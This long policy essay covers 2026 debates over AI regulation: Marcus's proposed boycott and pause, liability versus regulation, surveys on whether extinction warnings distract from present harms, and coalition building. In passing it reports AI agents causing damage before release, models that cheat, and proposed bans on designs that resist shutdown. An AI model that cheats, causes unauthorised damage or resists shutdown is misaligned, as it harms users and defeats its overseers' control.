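Six days after rejecting the ban, Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. He was responding to a series of public admissions by people at the leading companies. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been similarly candid. Marcus allowed that some of this might be marketing, and his own estimate of the chance of extinction was still low. But he noted that people who thought the risk was higher were carrying on without a plan, and complained that they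 were doing so without public consent.

He had also lost faith in the government. The senators had seemed eager to act when he testified in 2023, but more than three years later nothing substantial had come to a vote. He added that the White House had allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra without public comment, even though the model was harder to monitor. He called the boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort".

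He also proposed a pause on building, "or at least deploying", what he called *incorrigible AI*, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He said companies should stop making such systems and stop connecting them to the internet until there were better technical and political answers. He repeated that he saw no reason for a permanent ban on AI or on superintelligence.

This pause could be broader than it sounds, because Marcus set no minimum size for the models it covers. He identified the dangerous kind of AI as any system with a large language model at its core, and he has considered such systems untrustworthy since 2022. Taken literally, his pause would cover small chatbots that the Sanders–Casar pause would exempt because their training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Marcus's pause also goes further than the deployment pause he and Rempel Garner proposed in 2023,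 which makes sense now that OpenAI's agents have done damage before any release.

Marcus thought companies should either make LLMs reliable or go back to "square one" and make determinism the central mission. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that does not make it reliable, since an LLM with the randomness removed can still give the same wrong answer every time. Marcus wants software that follows instructions. Current models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that developers can make some progress toward this without abandoning LLMs.

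Marcus answered the question "what about China?" with "It is time to make a deal with China." He also relayed the journalist Derek Thompson's point that companies building something they believe to be dangerous because China will do so anyway ought to be very sure that China will.

### Liability and regulation

On 17 September Marcus responded to a different argument against new rules. In an interview that David Sacks then promoted, the investor Joe Lonsdale had said that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause and that this made regulation unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that companies should be liable but did not think this removed the need for regulation. He argued that flying would not be safe without both liability and aviation's several layers of regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official,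 gave cars, drugs and finance as further examples of industries where companies face government standards, verification and incident investigations as well as lawsuits.

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had asked Marcus why they shouldn't rely on lawsuits alone. Hawley said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch. Marcus answered that lawsuits would make many lawyers rich but would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. It was also unclear, he said, how copyright applied to AI, or whether Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, protected AI companies. He added that suing over individual false statements would not work against a foreign government that might produce billions of them.

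Mark Cuban, another investor, replied to Sacks that someone still has to write new liability laws for AI or work out how the existing ones apply. Courts also need a standard of conduct to judge a company by, and regulation is one source of it. By 2026 Hawley himself supported both liability and regulation. On the day of Marcus's essay, he wrote that AI executives who had predicted the end of the world were now asking for an antitrust exemption, and that Congress should instead make them liable for what their bots do.

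Capability skeptics can support liability without accepting any forecast, but Marcus goes further because many of the harms he fears would be irreversible or too large for any company to pay for.

### Whether the positions fit together

Marcus's positions are mostly consistent. Since 2023 he has held that a company should not release a system until it can show that the system is trustworthy, and that it should pay for any harm the system still causes. Drug-style approval, Aguirre's wording and the pause on incorrigible AI all follow that rule. A permanent ban conflicts with it because no evidence of trustworthiness would ever be enough.

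Marcus is less consistent about foreign competition. On 3 September he argued that a unilateral American ban was bound to leave the country behind. On 9 September he recommended a boycott of leading American products, and answered the objection about China by proposing a treaty that did not exist, which Sanders and Casar also wanted. He could reply that a pause would set the country back less than a permanent ban, and that he would gladly end it once the companies had fixed the problems. That works if the pause is short. But he also wrote that the industry admits it has no real way to make LLMs reliable, in which case the pause could last for many years.

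| Proposal | What would stop | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | A new law | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The government |
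| Aguirre's wording | More capable, general and autonomous systems than today's | Proof of safety from the developer | An independent authority |
| Marcus's pause | Building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust | Better technical and political answers | Not specified |

The bill's pause is in one respect the weakest of these, because it ends when the government has rules, whether or not anyone knows how to make AI safe. The approval process that follows would have to impose the safety requirement that Aguirre's wording includes from the start.

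A conditional pause and a ban may look the same for a long time. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a developer will become able to prove its system safe. A conditional pause would then last 20 years on average. Under a ban, Congress would also have to change the law. If there were a 10% chance of that each year once the proof existed, the ban would last 30 years on average. Someone more hopeful might put the yearly chance of a proof at 25%, in which case the pause would last four years on average and the ban 14. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that optimists about safety care so much more about the difference because a ban would make their wait three and a half times as long, compared with one and a half times for pessimists.

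Pessimists also have a reason to want Congress involved. Companies can lobby any authority that has the power to approve systems. Hawley made this point about agencies in 2023. If lobbying gave the authority a 10% chance each year of approving a system on inadequate evidence, it would have about a 66% chance of avoiding that mistake for four years, but only about a 12% chance of avoiding it for 20. The longer it takes to make superintelligence safe, the more a conditional pause depends on the people in charge of it. Congress can give in to lobbying too, but repealing a ban requires both houses and usually the president's approval, and it happens in public.

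So people who expect quite different things from Aguirre's wording could all support it until the first developer applied. Marcus would expect LLMs to fail the test and other methods to pass it one day. Someone who thinks alignment is decades away would expect everything to fail, and an engineer at an AI company might hope to pass within a couple of years.

Casar has since moved some way towards a condition of his own. In a November interview that Reason links to, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and wanted the restriction to last "until we have better control on the situation". He said the bill should be a priority in the new Congress, where he thought it might even win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

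## Does a broad coalition dilute either side's aims?

Marcus complained that the Sanders–Casar bill neglected current risks. AI ethics critics have similarly worried since 2023 that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Many catastrophic-risk advocates fear instead that allies who care mainly about jobs, children or copyright will let lawmakers drop the provisions against catastrophe. If either fear is right, one side could lose by cooperating even when it likes the proposed law.

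### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

The distraction objection is that the public has limited attention, legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so whatever extinction risk receives is taken from other issues. The DAIR statement made this objection, as did Zoe Lofgren when she opposed SB 1047. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 Nature editorial also made it, calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

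Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that their tone would not vary with the topic.

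Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could produce such a difference, after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

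| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
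| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant is an increase. If extinction stories distracted people from these harms, the differences should be negative. In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

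The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample in Study 3, and the fall disappeared. The reported P value suggests that Study 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. The designs also differed, as Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate one statement per type of risk, while Study 3 had each person rate all the statements.

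Catastrophic-risk advocates were pleased with the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks did "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution is right, partly because someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to pick a subject. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to such a choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas,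 funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites researchers who think influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

A later American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), made people choose between messages about AI. It showed 1,063 people four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Of the six themes covered by the 18 messages, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the public's indifference may apply more to extinction than to catastrophe in general. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, and they tested which messages persuade people, not whether hearing one weakens concern about another. Still, present harms don't seem to be crowded out, since they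 ranked highest when people had to choose.

### Legislators' time and funders' money

The evidence about institutions is thinner. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the 2023 extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. But three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk.

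State laws on present harms still far outnumber the two on frontier models. It therefore seems unlikely that the extinction debate has strongly distracted legislators from present harms, though nobody knows how many more laws on those harms would have passed without it. Distraction is more plausible at particular events, such as the British summit, where organisers have a fixed number of seats and sessions to allocate.

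### How far the two research communities work together

Researchers' time is scarce too, and their output is easier to count. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety research had evidently not displaced ethics research at these conferences. "Safety" here included work on making models robust, so many of the safety researchers may not particularly fear catastrophe.

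Roytburg and Miller then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 51% if authors in the two fields had paired up at random. The separation is real, but narrower than that figure suggests. The published figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation counts only people who work purely in one field, which would leave out the 51% of authors in the network whose papers mix the two.

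Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general. Their better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

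Co-authorship shows little about what each field thinks of the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers on how seriously they discussed the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' concerns. They checked 272 of the scores themselves and reached substantial agreement with the model, but only after reading its reasons and revising some of their own judgments.

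| How papers treated the other field | Number or share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither discussed its positions in depth nor combined concerns | 95.4% |
| Combined concerns without discussing the disagreement in depth | 72 |
| Did both | 59 |
| Discussed its positions in order to reject them | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the first group "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal. That is probably too harsh for most papers, since someone studying bias in lending has no particular reason to discuss runaway agents. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be in the last group, but that group holds fewer than 1% of all papers. The dispute after the pause letter was far more bitter than is typical of the research.

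Among the 163 papers outside the first group, about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with what safety tests can and can't establish. Arnold and Toner had hoped to build on this common interest in better measurement. The fields had less in common on enforcement. Of the papers that both discussed the disagreement and combined concerns, 13 of the 38 safety papers addressed the knowledge and authority that public oversight needs, compared with only 1 of the 21 ethics papers.

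The two fields' goals can also conflict, in which case cooperation could dilute one side's aims even if the allies worked well together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made the models' predictions biased against marginalized groups. If a law covered both harms, whoever wrote its tests would have to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

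### Whether the safety movement should broaden

Catastrophic-risk advocates have argued about the second fear mostly among themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the case for a broader movement in spring 2026, after a protest outside Anthropic's office had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turned up would shape the result. He thought jobs, surveillance, children and data centers could draw people to a protest better than talk of extinction could. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, said advocates had to take "side roads to get to the destination". The article added that existential risk already came last among the public's concerns about AI, so it might need a coalition to get onto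 the agenda.

The fullest case against this came earlier, in September 2025, from the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who want AI regulated have other reasons than loss of control, so a mass movement would have to recruit on jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies.
2. Useful safety policy changes as the technology does, but members of a movement commit to specific demands and see a change of course as betrayal.
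3. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so leaders can't easily show members why the demands must change.
4. The movement therefore drifts towards its more popular causes, and politicians can satisfy it with laws that do little about catastrophe.

Leicht also feared that a movement built with safety funders' money would discredit existing support. He thought the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws because opposition to it looked genuine. He believed opponents of regulation would have dismissed the calls and letters if they could have traced them to a paid campaign.

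Later events support the second step. Leicht cited a training threshold of around 10²⁵ operations as an example of a demand that had already become unworkable, and a year later Sanders and Casar put that number in their bill. The first step also fits the message test, in which messages about jobs easily outperformed messages about extinction. The fourth is a prediction, and McCoy answers that advocates who stay out of mass politics will have their concerns left out anyway.

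One reader of Transformer warned that a movement built around left-wing causes would have no influence on a right-wing administration. Another objected to the article's advice to give a central place to people AI has already harmed, arguing that extinction would affect everyone equally. This reader also thought unemployment was a matter for AI governance in general, not for AI safety.

Leicht's alternative is more like a coalition than his essay's title suggests. He wants separate groups with narrow causes, such as labour or copyright, and his model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Each group would speak for its own members and cooperate with the others bill by bill. This suits an incompletely theorized agreement better than a single movement does, because nobody has to persuade an actor to care about rogue AI agents. But separate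 groups may not find a common demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* saw "little cohesion" among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a planned data center and researchers writing about the singularity.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a broad coalition around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles under five headings that it published in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, have signed it, along with 904 other people and 313 organisations. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, according to the newspaper Dawn.

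The catastrophic-risk demands come first and include off-switches for powerful systems, a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown, and review of highly autonomous systems before development. The principle on superintelligence repeats the 2025 statement almost word for word. Later principles cover monopolies, addictive chatbots, privacy and legal liability. One of them serves both sides because it would make executives criminally responsible for prohibited products aimed at children and for catastrophic harm.

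Much of this should appeal to capability skeptics. Companies would have to describe their systems' limitations honestly and would be legally liable for misrepresenting what the systems can do. Chatbots would need testing before release "like drugs", a comparison Marcus has used since 2023. But none of the four signatories named above is a capability skeptic, and it is unclear whether Marcus signed. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, comes closest to a skeptical position in a supplementary statement. It supports "the spirit" of the principles but adds that people must recognize the technology's limitations and should not concede that its adoption is inevitable.

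The declaration is some evidence against the fear of dilution, since catastrophic-risk advocates gained hundreds of allies without giving up their main demand. But it was easy to agree on because nobody had to rank its 33 principles. A legislator could enact the ones on children, ignore the rest and still claim to be acting on the declaration. A poll published with it found that 73% of likely voters favoured protecting children from manipulative AI and 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. Support was similar, but the message test suggests that voters would push much harder for protecting children.

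The Future of Life Institute's own work has also broadened. The news items accompanying its *Statement of shared principles on AI* include a partnership with Florida on dangerous AI companion apps and a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human, both from March 2026. Leicht might call this drift, but it could equally be one of Sherman's side roads. The test is whether the institute keeps spending money and political favours on the superintelligence principle when a child-safety law is within reach.

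### Who has dropped catastrophic provisions so far

Since 2024, allies with other priorities have rarely weakened the catastrophic-risk provisions in AI bills. The actors' union still supported SB 1047 after Anthropic's requests led to the August cuts to the bill, and in New York, Governor Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act.

The Cruz–Blackburn compromise of 2025 was a more direct test, because its exceptions did not cover laws on catastrophic risk. Public Citizen rejected the compromise as worthless, which is weak evidence of how the group would respond to a better offer.

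Bernie Sanders, a populist with many grievances against technology companies, has moved in the opposite direction from the one Leicht predicted. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, at their institute in Berkeley. His data center bill in March still combined both sides' concerns, but by September he was proposing a separate bill to ban superintelligence. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting changed his priorities.

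The danger seems greater when opponents of state regulation, or a company such as Anthropic, can choose which state laws to exempt. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both exempt child-safety laws. Neither has passed, so nobody yet knows whether children's advocates would keep fighting a bill with that exemption.
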